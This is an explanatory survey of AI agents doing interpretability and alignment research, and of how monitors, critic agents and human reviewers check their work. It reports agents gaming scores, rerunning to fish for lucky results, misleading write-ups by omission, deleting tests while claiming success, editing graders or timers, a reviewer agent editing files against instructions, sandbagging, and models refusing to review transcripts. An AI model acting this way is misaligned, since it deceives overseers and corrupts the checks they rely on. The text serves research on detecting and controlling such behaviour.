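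Rephrasing an explanation can also change its score for reasons unrelated to its meaning. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) scored paraphrases of the same explanations and measured how much of the variation came from lasting differences between features. These differences accounted for 82% of the variation in detection scores on one model and 93% on the other. For fuzzing scores they accounted for only 24% and 27%, so most of the variation had some other source, such as the wording. The researchers also found that an individual feature's score depends heavily on which texts they sample, while averages over many features vary less. The averages in the SPAR study are therefore better evidence than the "so far" example.

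The agent did beat Delphi on some features. Delphi explained one feature as the preposition "on", while the agent correctly explained it as words related to television. The agent's explanations were also usually shorter and easier to read. But it sometimes found the right explanation partway through a run and then replaced it with a worse one. Both the agent and Delphi did worse than a simple script that tried several styles of explanation and kept the highest-scoring one.

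### A limit in the scores or in the features

Parkhamchuk and Payne consider two possible reasons why neither the agent nor the experts beat Delphi. The first is that better explanations may not get higher scores. The second is that many SAE features may have no short, accurate explanation, because a feature can mix several concepts or cover only part of one. They treat the experts' results as weak evidence for the second reason.

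Their evidence for this includes a comparison of features by how much of each feature's activation falls on a single token. The best of the three methods averaged 91.6% on features with at least half of their activation on one token, while the best averaged 76.7% on features with less than a tenth. However, each group had only five features, and a rule about one token is also easier for a judge to apply.

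The human comparison seems to be better evidence of a limitation of the scores. All three methods explained the same 27 features, so messy features alone can't explain why the experts scored so far below the others. The experts' explanations might really have been worse, since the case that they were better rests mainly on criteria the researchers chose. But the "so far" and next-word examples clearly show explanations scoring lower because they included extra information.

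Some features that seem uninterpretable from their scores may just need a different kind of explanation. Paulo and colleagues describe a feature that makes Gemma 2 9B produce words about reputation. Its detection score was only 0.6, because no simple description of the input fits it. They proposed a separate score for how well an explanation describes the effect of steering a feature, and features with low fuzzing scores did slightly better on it.

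A high score can mislead too. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on language models whose weights they had randomised. In many settings, especially with larger models, the features got fuzzing scores similar to those from trained models. The features of the randomised models tended to respond to only one or a few tokens, which makes them easy to describe. The scores accurately measured how well the descriptions matched when these features were active, but they did not show that the underlying model had learned nothing.

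A rule can even score well on fuzzing without using the explanation. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined 1,001 fuzzing runs stored on Neuronpedia for 500 GPT-2 features. The site had cut most of the activating texts so that the strongest token was in the middle. A rule that output yes whenever the middle token was marked reached a balanced accuracy of 0.979, while the judge models, which did read the explanations, reached 0.838. Chen had to reconstruct the marks because Neuronpedia doesn't store them, but a rule that only counted the marks relied on fewer assumptions and still reached 0.969.

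Chen found no sign that the judges used the middle-token shortcut, and did not show that the resulting rankings of features were wrong. But the result means that a score of 0.84 alone is not evidence for an explanation. Chen recommends comparing it with the score of the best rule that ignores the explanation, and with the judge's score when given an explanation of a different feature. An agent working towards the score adds a further risk, because it could discover the shortcut and write that rule in place of an explanation.

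There may also be a limit in the features themselves. The abstract of *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, from EleutherAI, says that explanation-based scores make it difficult to separate how interpretable a feature is from how well the models wrote and judged its explanation. *Multi-shot AutoInterp* suggests that some features may seem uninterpretable because earlier studies allowed only one attempt at an explanation. The SPAR agent had many attempts and didn't improve on Delphi, but the score it was trying to raise penalised some of the right revisions.

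### Anthropic's automated alignment researchers

Anthropic has given agents a different kind of research, in which they train models instead of explaining them. In spring 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, asked nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 to train a strong model using only the answers of a weaker one. The score was the share of the performance gap recovered:

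(trained model − weak teacher) / (strong model trained on correct answers − weak teacher)

Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning earlier methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, at a cost of about $18,000.

The agents also gamed the evaluation. Some relied on patterns in the data that happened to correlate with the right answers, and some kept the luckiest of many runs. Others got answers without solving the problem, sometimes from the scoring system. The researchers had predicted none of this, and when they patched the environment, the agents found new ways around it. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the researchers detected and disqualified these entries.

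Legitimate methods also varied in how well they transferred. The best one, developed on chat data, scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding. The second-best scored 0.75 on mathematics but made coding performance worse. When the researchers tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, the improvement was too small to distinguish from noise.

Some methods that exploited patterns in the mathematics and coding data also did well on harder questions that Wen and colleagues had set aside, presumably because those questions contained the same patterns. The researchers therefore recommend testing on entirely new datasets.

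#### The August study

A follow-up in August 2026, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner), used several tests that the agents could not see. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and trained small open models to reduce ten alignment failures, one at a time. The failures included deception, sycophancy, power seeking, privacy violations and following malicious instructions hidden in data.

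For each failure, the agents worked towards three to five public benchmarks. On each one, the researchers measured how much of the gap to a perfect score a method closed:

(new score − original score) / (1 − original score)

Going from 0.60 to 0.80 closes half the gap. The overall score was the geometric mean across benchmarks, so a method that closed 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and nothing on a third would score zero, despite an ordinary average of 53%. The researchers also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities. This check was fairly loose, and scores on an instruction-following test fell for all ten reported methods, in several cases by about 10 points.

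The researchers then used tests that were not part of the agents' score. Each of the ten failures had one further benchmark that the agents never saw, and the top method beat the untrained model on all ten. The researchers also used these benchmarks to choose which leading methods to study further, so Petri, the automated tester that holds conversations with a model, is a stronger test of those methods. In Petri's tests, the chosen methods did better than the untrained model on almost every failure. They also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

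As a human baseline, 28 safety researchers had up to eight hours each to propose methods for seven of the failures. The best agent method beat the best human proposal on all seven. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the human researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' best method was the highest-scoring of about 150. The size of the agents' lead also depends on whether averages or best methods are compared. On deception, the agents closed an average of 85% of the gap across runs and the human proposals closed an average of 20%, but Anthropic also reports that the best agent method was only 20% better than the best human one.

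A monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 methods, or 2.4%. In most cases, an agent reran the same model in the hope of a lucky score, and none of the 39 became a reported result. The researchers point out that these agents were not trying very hard to avoid detection.

### What researchers can hold back

The August study depended on having several independent ways to measure the same failure. Other groups had already published deception benchmarks built from different data, so the researchers could show the agents some of them and hide another. Having several benchmarks seems to have been important, because the agents' methods did not generalise when they worked towards only one.

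The SPAR agent was in a similar position. Its three scores used different procedures, but all measured whether the explanation picks out the texts or tokens that activate a feature. Holding back some texts for testing is easy, because running the target model on a new text gives the true activations. Delphi is meant to do this, but Chen found that in the current version, 10 of the 50 test texts for each feature had also gone to the model that wrote the explanation. Testing on fresh texts would expose an explanation that fits only the examples the agent saw, but not one that omits the feature's effect on the output, because the scores don't measure that effect on any text.

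A hidden test of a different kind could do so. For example, researchers could let an agent study which texts activate a feature, then test whether its explanation predicts the effect of steering with that feature. Tan and colleagues did something similar. They graded agents' choice of features partly on steering, and hid the evaluation texts and the experts' choices from the agents. Their test covers only 20 concepts, however, and someone had to choose a good reference feature for each. A failed steering test would also be hard to interpret, since a feature can track something in the input without having much effect on what the model writes.

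For most interpretability claims, such as that an attention head copies names or that a circuit is complete, researchers don't even have a second benchmark to hide from the agent. Planting a behaviour in a model gives them a hidden answer to check against, but only for behaviours that someone thought to plant.

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that alignment research contains many tasks of this kind, which are hard to supervise. They warn that automating it could produce convincing but badly misleading safety assessments, even if the agents don't intend to sabotage the work. Based on three case studies at the research organisation Arcadia Impact, *automated alignment runs are hard to study* reports that agents often misunderstood a task's purpose when they worked towards a metric. The SPAR agent, which neglected steering, is a small example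 of how this could happen in interpretability. Its explanations could correctly describe when a feature is active without mentioning what the feature makes the model do.

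## Using other AI systems to check the reports

Detection and fuzzing scores rate an agent's explanation but don't cover the experiments behind it. Checking whether those experiments took place, and whether they support the conclusion, requires reading the code and results. This is slow, and several groups have tried using other AI systems to do it.

### The errors a reviewer has to catch

*You and Your Research Agent*, by the interpretability company Goodfire, describes three errors the company has seen in its own research agents. It attributes all three to a bias towards optimism.

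- An agent that gets stuck may invent data. In Goodfire's example, an agent that can't download a dataset draws a figure with the trend it would have expected the data to show.
- An agent with a weak result may present it as a strong one. It might call an F1 score of 0.5 "meaningful signal" (F1 measures how well a classifier does, from 0 to 1), or build its write-up around the one input in 100 that worked.
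- An agent may take a bug for a discovery. For example, a mistake in its code produces 100% accuracy, and the agent accepts the result at face value.

A reviewer needs different material to catch invented data, oversold results and bugs. Invented data shows up in the code, where a line generates numbers instead of loading them. A weak result is often visible in the report, next to the sentence that oversells it. Bugs can be harder to catch, because the agent has accurately reported what its code produced. The reviewer has to notice that the result is suspicious and then work out what went wrong.

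Goodfire expects many of these errors to disappear as models improve. Much stronger models were still overselling weak results in October 2026, when *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) presented early results from InnovationEval. In this test, from the research group Epoch AI, an agent must invent a training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published. The human technique was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, neither of which had seen the SDPO paper, each had 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access.

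On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain over the existing baseline. It also made training much slower, and the figure fell to 15% when Owen and Bye adjusted for this. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

The agents' own write-ups gave a better impression. Both agents had rerun nearly identical training runs, which makes a useless method more likely to look good by chance. Their transcripts show they knew this would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up mentioned them only in passing and only for some metrics. Sol's write-up didn't mention its reruns. Both agents also barely acknowledged the existing methods they had built on, and described their own mechanisms in detail although these had little effect.

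Owen and Bye add that the write-ups weren't directly untrue. They misled by omission, so a reviewer who checked every sentence against the facts could have approved them. The reruns were visible in the transcripts. GPT-6 Astra, a later model, also left out something that was visible in its transcript. It had probably seen the SDPO paper in training, and it got the highest score by partly reimplementing SDPO. It had searched the code it was given for the name, but it presented the method without mentioning SDPO.

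InnovationEval has so far covered only one task, which is about training models rather than explaining them. But an interpretability agent that tries several ablations and reports only the one that worked would mislead its readers in the same way.

### Critic agents

A critic agent reviews another agent's experiment or report for errors. Goodfire runs some critics after an experiment has finished to point out mistakes, flaws in the method and other limitations. Others work during the experiment and step in when the agent tries to take a shortcut. Goodfire built these with hooks, a Claude Code feature that can run a check at set points in a session. Researchers can also discuss an ongoing session with a second model. In one case, GPT-5 read Claude Code's transcripts and found an error in experiment code that Claude Sonnet 4 had written.

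A live critic can stop an agent before it bases further experiments on invented data, but it can't check whether the final report matches the results because the investigation is unfinished. A critic that works afterwards can make that comparison, but by then the agent may have used its whole budget on a flawed experiment. An agent that revises its work until a live critic stops objecting may also learn only how to satisfy the critic, a risk that automatic scores share.

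AI critics need a readable record of what an agent did. Goodfire found that agents running ordinary scripts left many near-identical files with confusing names, so it now has them work in notebooks, which keep the code, results and comments in one file. Notebooks also help human reviewers, who can't keep up with the agents' findings. Goodfire calls the growing backlog of unchecked findings "validation debt".

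Goodfire's account gives examples of what critics caught but no rates, so it can't tell a reader how much they miss.

### MechEvalAgent

Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *The Story is Not the Science*, compared a critic with human reviewers on 30 interpretability projects. Their system, MechEvalAgent, is a group of agents built on Claude Code. It receives the report together with the plan, the code, the data and a guide to the code, and it can run the code itself. It then fills in a checklist of pass-or-fail items under three headings:

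| | What the agents check | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence | The conclusions match the recorded results, the code follows the plan, the effects are large enough to matter, and the report gives reasons and margins of error | A report stated that its results "strongly" supported a proposed circuit, although the circuit alone slightly favoured the wrong answer |
| Reproducibility | The code runs and computes what it should, and a fresh attempt gives the same results | An agent had calculated a correlation on only the first 20 examples without mentioning it |
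| Generalisability | The finding holds on a new model and a new input, and any new method works on a similar task | Failures occurred only in human-written projects, where the code often suited only one kind of model |

To test reproducibility, one agent repeats the experiment in a fresh session. It can see the plan and the code but not the report, so that it doesn't copy the conclusions or work backwards from them. Another agent then compares the new results with the original ones and accepts differences of up to 5%. This check revealed the unmentioned restriction to 20 examples. The original agent had reported a correlation of 0.66, but the replication used the full dataset and got 0.72. The human reviewer had found nothing wrong with that project.

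In ten of the 30 projects, an agent tried to replicate published findings. In another ten, an agent worked on open questions, such as how a model detects sarcasm. The remaining ten were published projects by human researchers. MechEvalAgent reviewed each project three times, and a checklist item counted as failed if it failed in any review. Human experts independently worked through the same checklist and ran the code themselves.

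The human reviewers found 87 failures. MechEvalAgent caught 67 of these, or 77%, and reported 51 that the human reviewers hadn't. None of the 20 agent-written projects gave adequate margins of error for its main results, compared with 60% of the human-written ones.

The system and the human reviewers agreed on more than 80% of checklist items. Much of this agreement would be expected by chance, because about 77% of items passed in MechEvalAgent's reviews. Two reviewers who each passed a random 77% of items would agree about 65% of the time.

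Reading the code sometimes made MechEvalAgent's reviews fairer as well as stricter. In a project on how models represent uncertainty, the human reviewer criticised the agent for switching to a different model, GPT-2 Medium, without giving a reason. MechEvalAgent found that the code switched models only if the intended model failed to load. Human reviewers caught other problems, such as an agent reporting a support value of +0.13 for a neuron across a set of multilingual tasks when the value came from the translation task alone.

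Bai and colleagues also tested versions of the reviewer with less access. One version read only the final report, and another could read the code but not run it. Their agreement with the human reviewers averaged only about 45%. These versions were too strict and marked too many items as failed.

Three of the study's authors did all the human reviews, with one person per project. The same three rated MechEvalAgent's judgments, giving it more than 4.7 out of 5 on average, so no outside expert confirmed that the 51 extra failures were real. Some of the failures may also be trivial, such as repeated code, which does not make a finding false. The system and the human reviewers agreed only 30–40% of the time on whether code was redundant, mostly because the system objected to repeated blocks that the reviewers accepted.

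#### The reviewer's own errors

MechEvalAgent made some of the mistakes it was supposed to catch. In early runs it sometimes edited a project's source files to justify passing an item, although its instructions forbade edits. Bai and colleagues restricted its access to files and used version control to detect changes. When they told it to copy and rerun the exact code, it sometimes ran only certain functions or altered the copy without reporting it. It also marked corrected code as redundant, though it acknowledged in its explanation that the code fixed an earlier error.

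It was also lenient, and tended to pass an item if the checklist was at all ambiguous. Failing an item when any one of three reviews fails it partly corrects for this, but causes more false alarms. When Bai and colleagues required at least two of the three reviews to fail an item, agreement with the human reviewers rose to 89.4%.

#### What a pass means

A project can pass the whole checklist and still reach a false conclusion. In the invented example about the keys, the attention head may just copy whichever name came last, but replicating the agent's experiment would give the same numbers. Each generalisability item requires only one successful example, and any new sentence in which the recipient is the last person named would provide it. No item on the checklist requires the reviewer to look for a competing explanation.

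### Spotting misconduct in transcripts

METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, published a much larger test of a narrower skill, recognising an agent's misbehaviour from a transcript. Its dataset, MALT, contains 10,919 transcripts of agents working on software and research tasks. Some show reward hacking, where an agent gets round the rules of a task instead of solving it, and others show sandbagging, where an agent deliberately does worse than it could.

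The dataset has only 103 examples of reward hacking, all unprompted. METR found no natural examples of most kinds of sandbagging, so it told Claude 3.7 Sonnet to sabotage tasks and had another model remove any mention of this instruction from the reasoning.

In this test, a monitor is a language model that reads a transcript and scores how suspicious it is from 0 to 10. Researchers choose a threshold above which a transcript needs attention. A lower threshold catches more misbehaviour but also flags more innocent runs. METR set the threshold so that 5% of innocent transcripts would be flagged, roughly the number its staff could handle. At that threshold, the best monitors caught 87% of reward hacking and 78% of sandbagging.

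METR later warned that the AI agents it used to analyse a large security incident were often unreliable. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) then repeated the test, a year after the original, and added newer models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 4.8. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the best monitors now caught nearly all the reward hacking and around 80% of the sandbagging. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5 refused to review the transcripts. Hall and Thompson suspect a different prompt would have prevented the refusals, but they kept METR's wording so that the results would be comparable.

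Monitors therefore got hardly any better at detecting sandbagging over the year. One reason may be that sandbagging leaves less evidence than reward hacking. A reward hack usually appears in the code the agent writes, and METR found that monitors caught reward hacks about as often when the agent's reasoning was hidden. Hiding the reasoning did make sandbagging harder to detect. An agent that imitates a weaker model might leave nothing suspicious in any single transcript.

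Monitors can also miss obvious cases. In METR's original test, an agent that had to make a program faster instead slowed down the clock that timed it, so the program appeared to run 1,000 times faster. The agent's code included a comment about shrinking the time the scorer measured. OpenAI's o4-mini gave the transcript a suspicion score of 0 and wrote that the agent had not interfered with any timers. The newer monitors all caught a similar trick, in which OpenAI's o3 edited the function that graded its work so that every answer would pass.

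These results apply most directly to agents that invent data or fish for lucky results. They are much weaker evidence about honest mistakes, because METR mainly tested whether monitors could tell misbehaviour from entirely benign runs. A monitor that is good at noticing an intention to cheat may find nothing when an agent sincerely misreads a bug. *Hacking or Just Failing?* (2026) studied the difference between cheating and failing by giving identical inputs to a Gemini model and a small model with 8 billion parameters. The Gemini model was better at separating reward hacking from honest failure. It also succeeded at the task itself in 9 of 10 attempts, compared with 2 of 10 for the small model, and this ability may have helped it judge what had gone wrong.

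### Why most alarms can be false

Even a good reviewer produces mostly false alarms when the problem it looks for is rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 reports involve serious misconduct, and a reviewer catches 80% of those but wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It will flag 80 reports with misconduct and 495 without, so only about 14% of the flagged reports will involve misconduct.

In general, if *p* is the share of reports that are bad, *t* the share of bad reports the reviewer catches and *f* its false-alarm rate, the share of flagged reports that are really bad is

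pt / (pt + (1 − p)f).

The result depends heavily on *p*:

| Bad reports in 10,000 | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Flagged reports that are bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 80 | 20 | 495 | 14% |
| 200 | 160 | 40 | 490 | 25% |
| 1,000 | 800 | 200 | 450 | 64% |

The middle row is close to a rate measured in real use. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real coding sessions and found that agents severely misrepresented their success in about 2% of them. In one session, an agent deleted a test it couldn't convert, then announced that it had converted the set of tests.

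Lesser faults are much more common. MechEvalAgent found at least one coherence failure in 80% of the projects it reviewed. When most reports have a fault, few of the alarms are false. False alarms therefore make up the largest share of alarms for rare and serious misconduct, which is also what people would most want to catch.

Hall and Thompson conclude that monitors are better suited to estimating how common misbehaviour is than to catching every case. The estimate works by correcting for the expected errors. If the reviewer flags a share *q* of all reports, the true share of bad ones is

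p = (q − f) / (t − f).

In the example, *q* is 575/10,000, or 5.75%, which gives (0.0575 − 0.05)/(0.80 − 0.05) = 1%, the true share. But this requires an accurate figure for the false-alarm rate. If researchers believed that rate was 4% when it was 5%, they would estimate that 2.3% of reports were bad, more than twice the true share. The method is more robust when misbehaviour is common, or when researchers compare two agents using the same monitor and the same kind of task.

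A second reviewer could check the flagged reports. If it had the same error rates as the first and its mistakes were independent, it would again flag 64 of the 80 bad reports but only about 25 of the 495 sound ones. Of the remaining flags, 72% would be correct, but the number of bad reports missed would rise from 20 to 36. The improvement depends on the second reviewer not wrongly flagging the same sound reports as the first.

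### Shared blind spots

Extra reviewers can reduce missed errors, but only if they miss different ones. Suppose three reviewers each miss 20% of errors. If their misses are independent, only 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8% of errors will get past all three. But if 10% of errors are of a kind that none of them can detect, at least 10% will get past all three, more than 12 times as many, even though each reviewer's miss rate is still 20%. A fourth reviewer with the same blind spot wouldn't catch any of that 10%.

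Language models seem to share blind spots. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one follows from the other or contradicts it. The answer chosen by most of 100 people counted as correct. All nine models were wrong together on 5.1% of 1,000 pairs. If their errors had been independent, this would be expected on less than one pair. When the models were unanimous, they were right only 90.9% of the time. Some of the answers counted as wrong may have been reasonable, because Kohli deliberately included many pairs on which people disagreed.

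Kohli summarises such a panel by the number of independent judges that would provide as much information. For *n* judges whose errors have an average correlation of *r*, this is

n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

The panel is equivalent to *n* independent judges when their errors are unrelated (*r* = 0), and to only one when they always err together (*r* = 1). Kohli's nine judges had an average correlation of 0.391, so they were equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 independent judges. The best single model was about as accurate as the whole panel or more accurate, and more sophisticated ways of combining the votes recovered little of the lost accuracy.

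The problem may be worse among the strongest models. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked models which of two answers was better, and compared several panels on 400 pairs with known labels:

| Panel | Average accuracy of one judge | Error correlation | Worth in independent judges | Accuracy of majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
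| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| Those three and three Gemini models | 89% | 0.44 | 1.9 | 90.0% |
| All eleven of these models | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from different companies, yet they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Among the leading models, errors were about as strongly correlated between companies as between Google's Gemini models. Hossain and colleagues don't know the cause, but the correlation barely changed when they adjusted for how difficult the pairs were for the small models.

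The panel was most independent when it included the small models, because strong and weak models mostly made different mistakes. But its majority vote was slightly less accurate than that of the three strongest models, because the weak judges also outvoted correct answers. On a second set of 300 pairs, which were about safety, the leading models were much less accurate and the mixed panel did best. A weaker reviewer may therefore be worth including to raise objections for a person or a stronger model to check, even if its vote shouldn't count equally.

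These judges answered short questions, whereas a reviewer of an interpretability project can run code, so the correlations for that kind of review could be higher or lower. There are still reasons to expect reviewers to share some mistakes. Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 both remembered parts of the published indirect-object circuit, for example, and two reviewers that have learned the same account might both approve a finding because it sounds familiar. MechEvalAgent's replications have a related weakness because the same model repeats the work in a fresh session. If it misunderstands a library function the same way both times, the results will match even though both are wrong.

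Blind spots also distort estimates of how many errors remain. MechEvalAgent reported 118 failures, and the human reviewers had found 67 of them, or 57%. If the reviewers found the same share of all failures, their total of 87 implies that there are about 153. Together, the reviewers and MechEvalAgent found 138, which would leave about 15. This standard method assumes that all the reported failures are real and that the two searches are independent. If some failures are hard for both people and agents to notice, more than 15 remain, and we can't tell from the overlap how many more.

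### Preference for familiar work

A reviewer may also be too generous to work that resembles its own. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Judge Is Not Impartial* with eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. Each model answered 620 questions that doctors had asked during their work, then ranked all eight answers to each question without being told which model had written which.

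A model might rank its own answer highly because the answer is good. To allow for this, the researchers compared rankings of the same answer:

average rank from the seven other judges − rank from the model that wrote it

A positive result means that the model was more generous to its own answer than the other judges were. On average, models ranked their own answers 1.22 places higher than the other judges did, so an answer that the others placed at 4.5 would get about 3.3 from its own model. All eight models favoured themselves, including those whose answers the panel ranked among the worst. Giving the judges a list of criteria did not remove the effect. The effect was about half as large in longer conversations with a simulated patient.

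Hiding the authors' names doesn't prevent the bias. Ansari and colleagues found it with the names hidden, and it became slightly smaller when they revealed the names.

AI judges' preference for their own answers extends to answers from related models. In *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026), no judge assessed its own answers, but judges from four older families of open models still gave answers from their own family 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support than other judges gave them. This may be partly because the judges found text from their own family easier to predict. Adjusting for predictability reduced the effect by 61%, although that doesn't prove it was the cause. The same judges reversed their decision in 55.4% of comparisons when the researchers swapped the order of the answers, so a comparison made in only one order is unreliable.

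Both studies asked judges to choose between answers. A critic that looks for errors in a single report could have a weaker preference for familiar work, or show it in another way, such as by accepting reasoning it would have followed itself. Hall and Thompson have begun to study whether a model can fairly audit another model from the same company.

Until there is better evidence, it makes sense to use a reviewer from a different model family, as Goodfire did when GPT-5 checked Claude's code. This should reduce favouritism, but the results from Hossain and colleagues suggest that it won't do much to reduce shared errors if both models are among the strongest available. Running the code helps with both problems because it gives the same result whichever model wrote the report, though the reviewer still has to run the right code and interpret the result.

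Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to measure how accurate each judge is and which mistakes the judges share. For interpretability, these would be projects whose faults people had already identified. The human reviewers in the MechEvalAgent study spent an average of 2.2 hours per project, so labelling 100 projects would take about 220 hours. It would be quicker to plant faults in sound projects, for example by making the code ablate the wrong head or replacing a dataset with random numbers, and see which faults all the judges miss.

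## Whether people can review the findings

AI reviewers can sort an agent's findings and object to some of them, but a person still has to decide which objections to accept. Goodfire considers human verification the main bottleneck to running more experiments with research agents. The company can put several agents on one question at once, while the number of researchers who can check the results stays the same.

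Validation debt is the stock of findings that no person has checked. It grows whenever agents produce findings faster than people can check them. Suppose a team's agents report 100 findings a week, and its two reviewers each spend 20 hours a week checking them. Human reviewers in the MechEvalAgent study averaged 2.2 hours per check. At that rate, the team would check 18 findings a week, and the debt would grow by 82 a week, passing 4,000 within a year. Adding two more reviewers would only slow the growth to 64 a week.

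### Shallow and deep debt

Goodfire thinks this backlog is less serious in research than in software. Coding agents create "deep" validation debt, because they can quickly build an application that no person understands. The developers then can't fix a bug or add a feature themselves, so they ask the agents to do it, which makes the code even harder to follow. Experimenting agents create "shallow" debt, because an unreviewed result doesn't stop anyone from working on a related question. For example, someone can study how a model handles names even if nobody has read the notebook on how it handles dates.

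Goodfire reports that its researchers often start a set of parallel follow-up experiments right after a first one succeeds. These experiments depend on the first result. For example, if an agent reports that a certain feature represents deception, five more agents might study which texts activate it, which attention heads write to it, and so on. If the first agent mistook a bug for a discovery, all five are studying the wrong feature. A person who checks the work of one of the five may find that the code runs, the numbers are right and the conclusion follows from them, and still miss the first agent's mistake.

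The more findings a conclusion depends on, the more likely it is that at least one of them is wrong. If each of *n* findings is independently right with probability *p*, the chance that all of them are right is *p*ⁿ. At 95% each, five findings are all right 77% of the time, and twenty are all right 36% of the time. Anyone who doubts a conclusion based on twenty findings has to recheck all of them.

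Release decisions can also depend on agents' findings. Treutlein and colleagues note that Anthropic cited its pre-release audits, which use an auditing agent, as evidence that its models were unlikely to sabotage the company. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low and refers readers to the company's August risk report for the reasons. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) gives four arguments that severe, pervasive misalignment is unlikely to have gone unnoticed, one of which is the alignment assessment. The other three offer some protection if the assessment is wrong, but a reader of the system card is several steps away from any transcript that an agent produced or scored.

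How soon someone corrects a wrong finding also matters. A year's delay does little harm if the finding stayed in a notebook, but if it helped to justify a model's release, people will have been using that model throughout the year.

Bowkis and colleagues describe two ways automated research could lead a developer to release a misaligned model. A single piece of research could contain an undetected systematic error, or someone could make a mistake when combining pieces that are each correct. Reviewers can't catch the second kind of mistake by checking findings one at a time. For example, an agent might correctly find that each of ten components plays no part in deception on the prompts it tried, then conclude without enough evidence that the model doesn't deceive.

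### The cost of checking everything

The agent that Parkhamchuk and Payne built in the SPAR study cost between $0.39 and $1.70 per feature. At those prices, explaining the 16,384 features of a fairly small SAE would cost about $6,400 to $28,000. If a person then spent ten minutes on each explanation, the checking would take

16,384 × 10 / 60 ≈ 2,730 hours,

or about 68 weeks of full-time work. At an assumed wage of $60 an hour, each check would cost $10, which is 6 to 26 times the price of the explanation. Agents may get cheaper, but ten minutes of a person's attention probably won't.

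Larger SAEs take proportionally longer to check. The one in SAEScientist-Bench has 131,072 features, and checking them at the same speed would take almost 22,000 hours, or about 11 working years.

Ten minutes is also a low estimate. In that time, a reviewer can look at some strongly activating texts and try a few sentences of their own, but probably can't steer the model, rerun the agent's code or look for a competing explanation. Those last three checks would expose many of the errors described so far.

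### What a random sample can establish

People don't need to check every explanation to find out roughly how reliable the set is. If a share *p* of the explanations is wrong, the chance that *n* random checks find no errors is about (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives the highest error rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean sample:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

A reviewer who finds no errors in 300 randomly chosen explanations can say with 95% confidence that at most 0.99% of all the explanations are wrong. Checking 300 takes 50 hours, while checking all of them would take 2,730.

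Even at a 1% error rate, about 164 of the 16,384 explanations would be wrong, and some of those errors could be serious. For example, an explanation might label a feature "polite phrases" and omit that it is also active when the model misleads a user. The chance that this explanation is among the 300 is 300/16,384, or 1.8%.

| Explanations checked | Time needed | Error rate if none are wrong | Chance of including one particular error |
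|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 17 hours | Below 3% | 0.6% |
| 300 | 50 hours | Below 1% | 1.8% |
| 1,000 | 167 hours | Below 0.3% | 6.1% |
| 15,565 | 2,594 hours | Below 0.01% | 95% |

If a reviewer checks a random sample of the findings, the chance that the sample includes a particular error equals the share of findings checked. A 95% chance of seeing the error requires checking 95% of the findings, which saves almost no work.

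These figures also assume that the reviewer recognises every error. If the reviewer notices only 60% of errors, finding none in a sample of 300 implies an error rate of at most about 1.7%, and the chance of both drawing and noticing the critical error falls to 1.1%. Sixty per cent is a reasonable guess, since human reviewers in the MechEvalAgent study had found 57% of the failures that the system reported, though some of the rest may not have been real.

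A sample with no errors is also unlikely at present, since 19 of the 50 Delphi explanations in the SPAR study failed a manual check. If those 50 were typical, about 26% to 52% of Delphi's explanations would fail by the same criteria, or roughly 4,200 to 8,500 in a set of 16,384. When the error rate is this high, a small sample is enough to show that the labels are unreliable, and reviewers' time is then better spent improving the method than checking more of its output.

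### Ranking findings by stakes

Reviewers can also start with the findings that matter most. If a safety team plans to monitor a model with 400 of the 16,384 features, reviewers can check all 400 in 67 hours and a random 300 of the others in another 50 hours to estimate the error rate in the rest. This takes about 4% of the time needed to check every feature.

This works because the team knows which features it will use. Ranking findings by how alarming they sound is less reliable. A feature described as "planning to mislead the user" would go near the top of the list and "polite phrases" near the bottom. But if "polite phrases" is the wrong explanation of a feature that is active during deception, nobody checks it because of that error. An omission can have the same effect. The attention head that copies passwords as well as recipients' names would look harmless if its one-line description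 mentioned only the names.

A ranking is safer if it uses something the agent didn't write, such as how much a model's answers on safety tests change when researchers steer with the feature. Such a ranking can still miss a feature that matters only in situations the tests don't cover, so a random sample of the low-ranked findings is also worth reviewing.

Audits already depend on ranking, because agents such as Anthropic's red-teaming agent produce many transcripts for people to read. Anthropic listed researchers' time as one of the two main difficulties with audits, and warned that people might not be able to keep up without help as the number of models grows.

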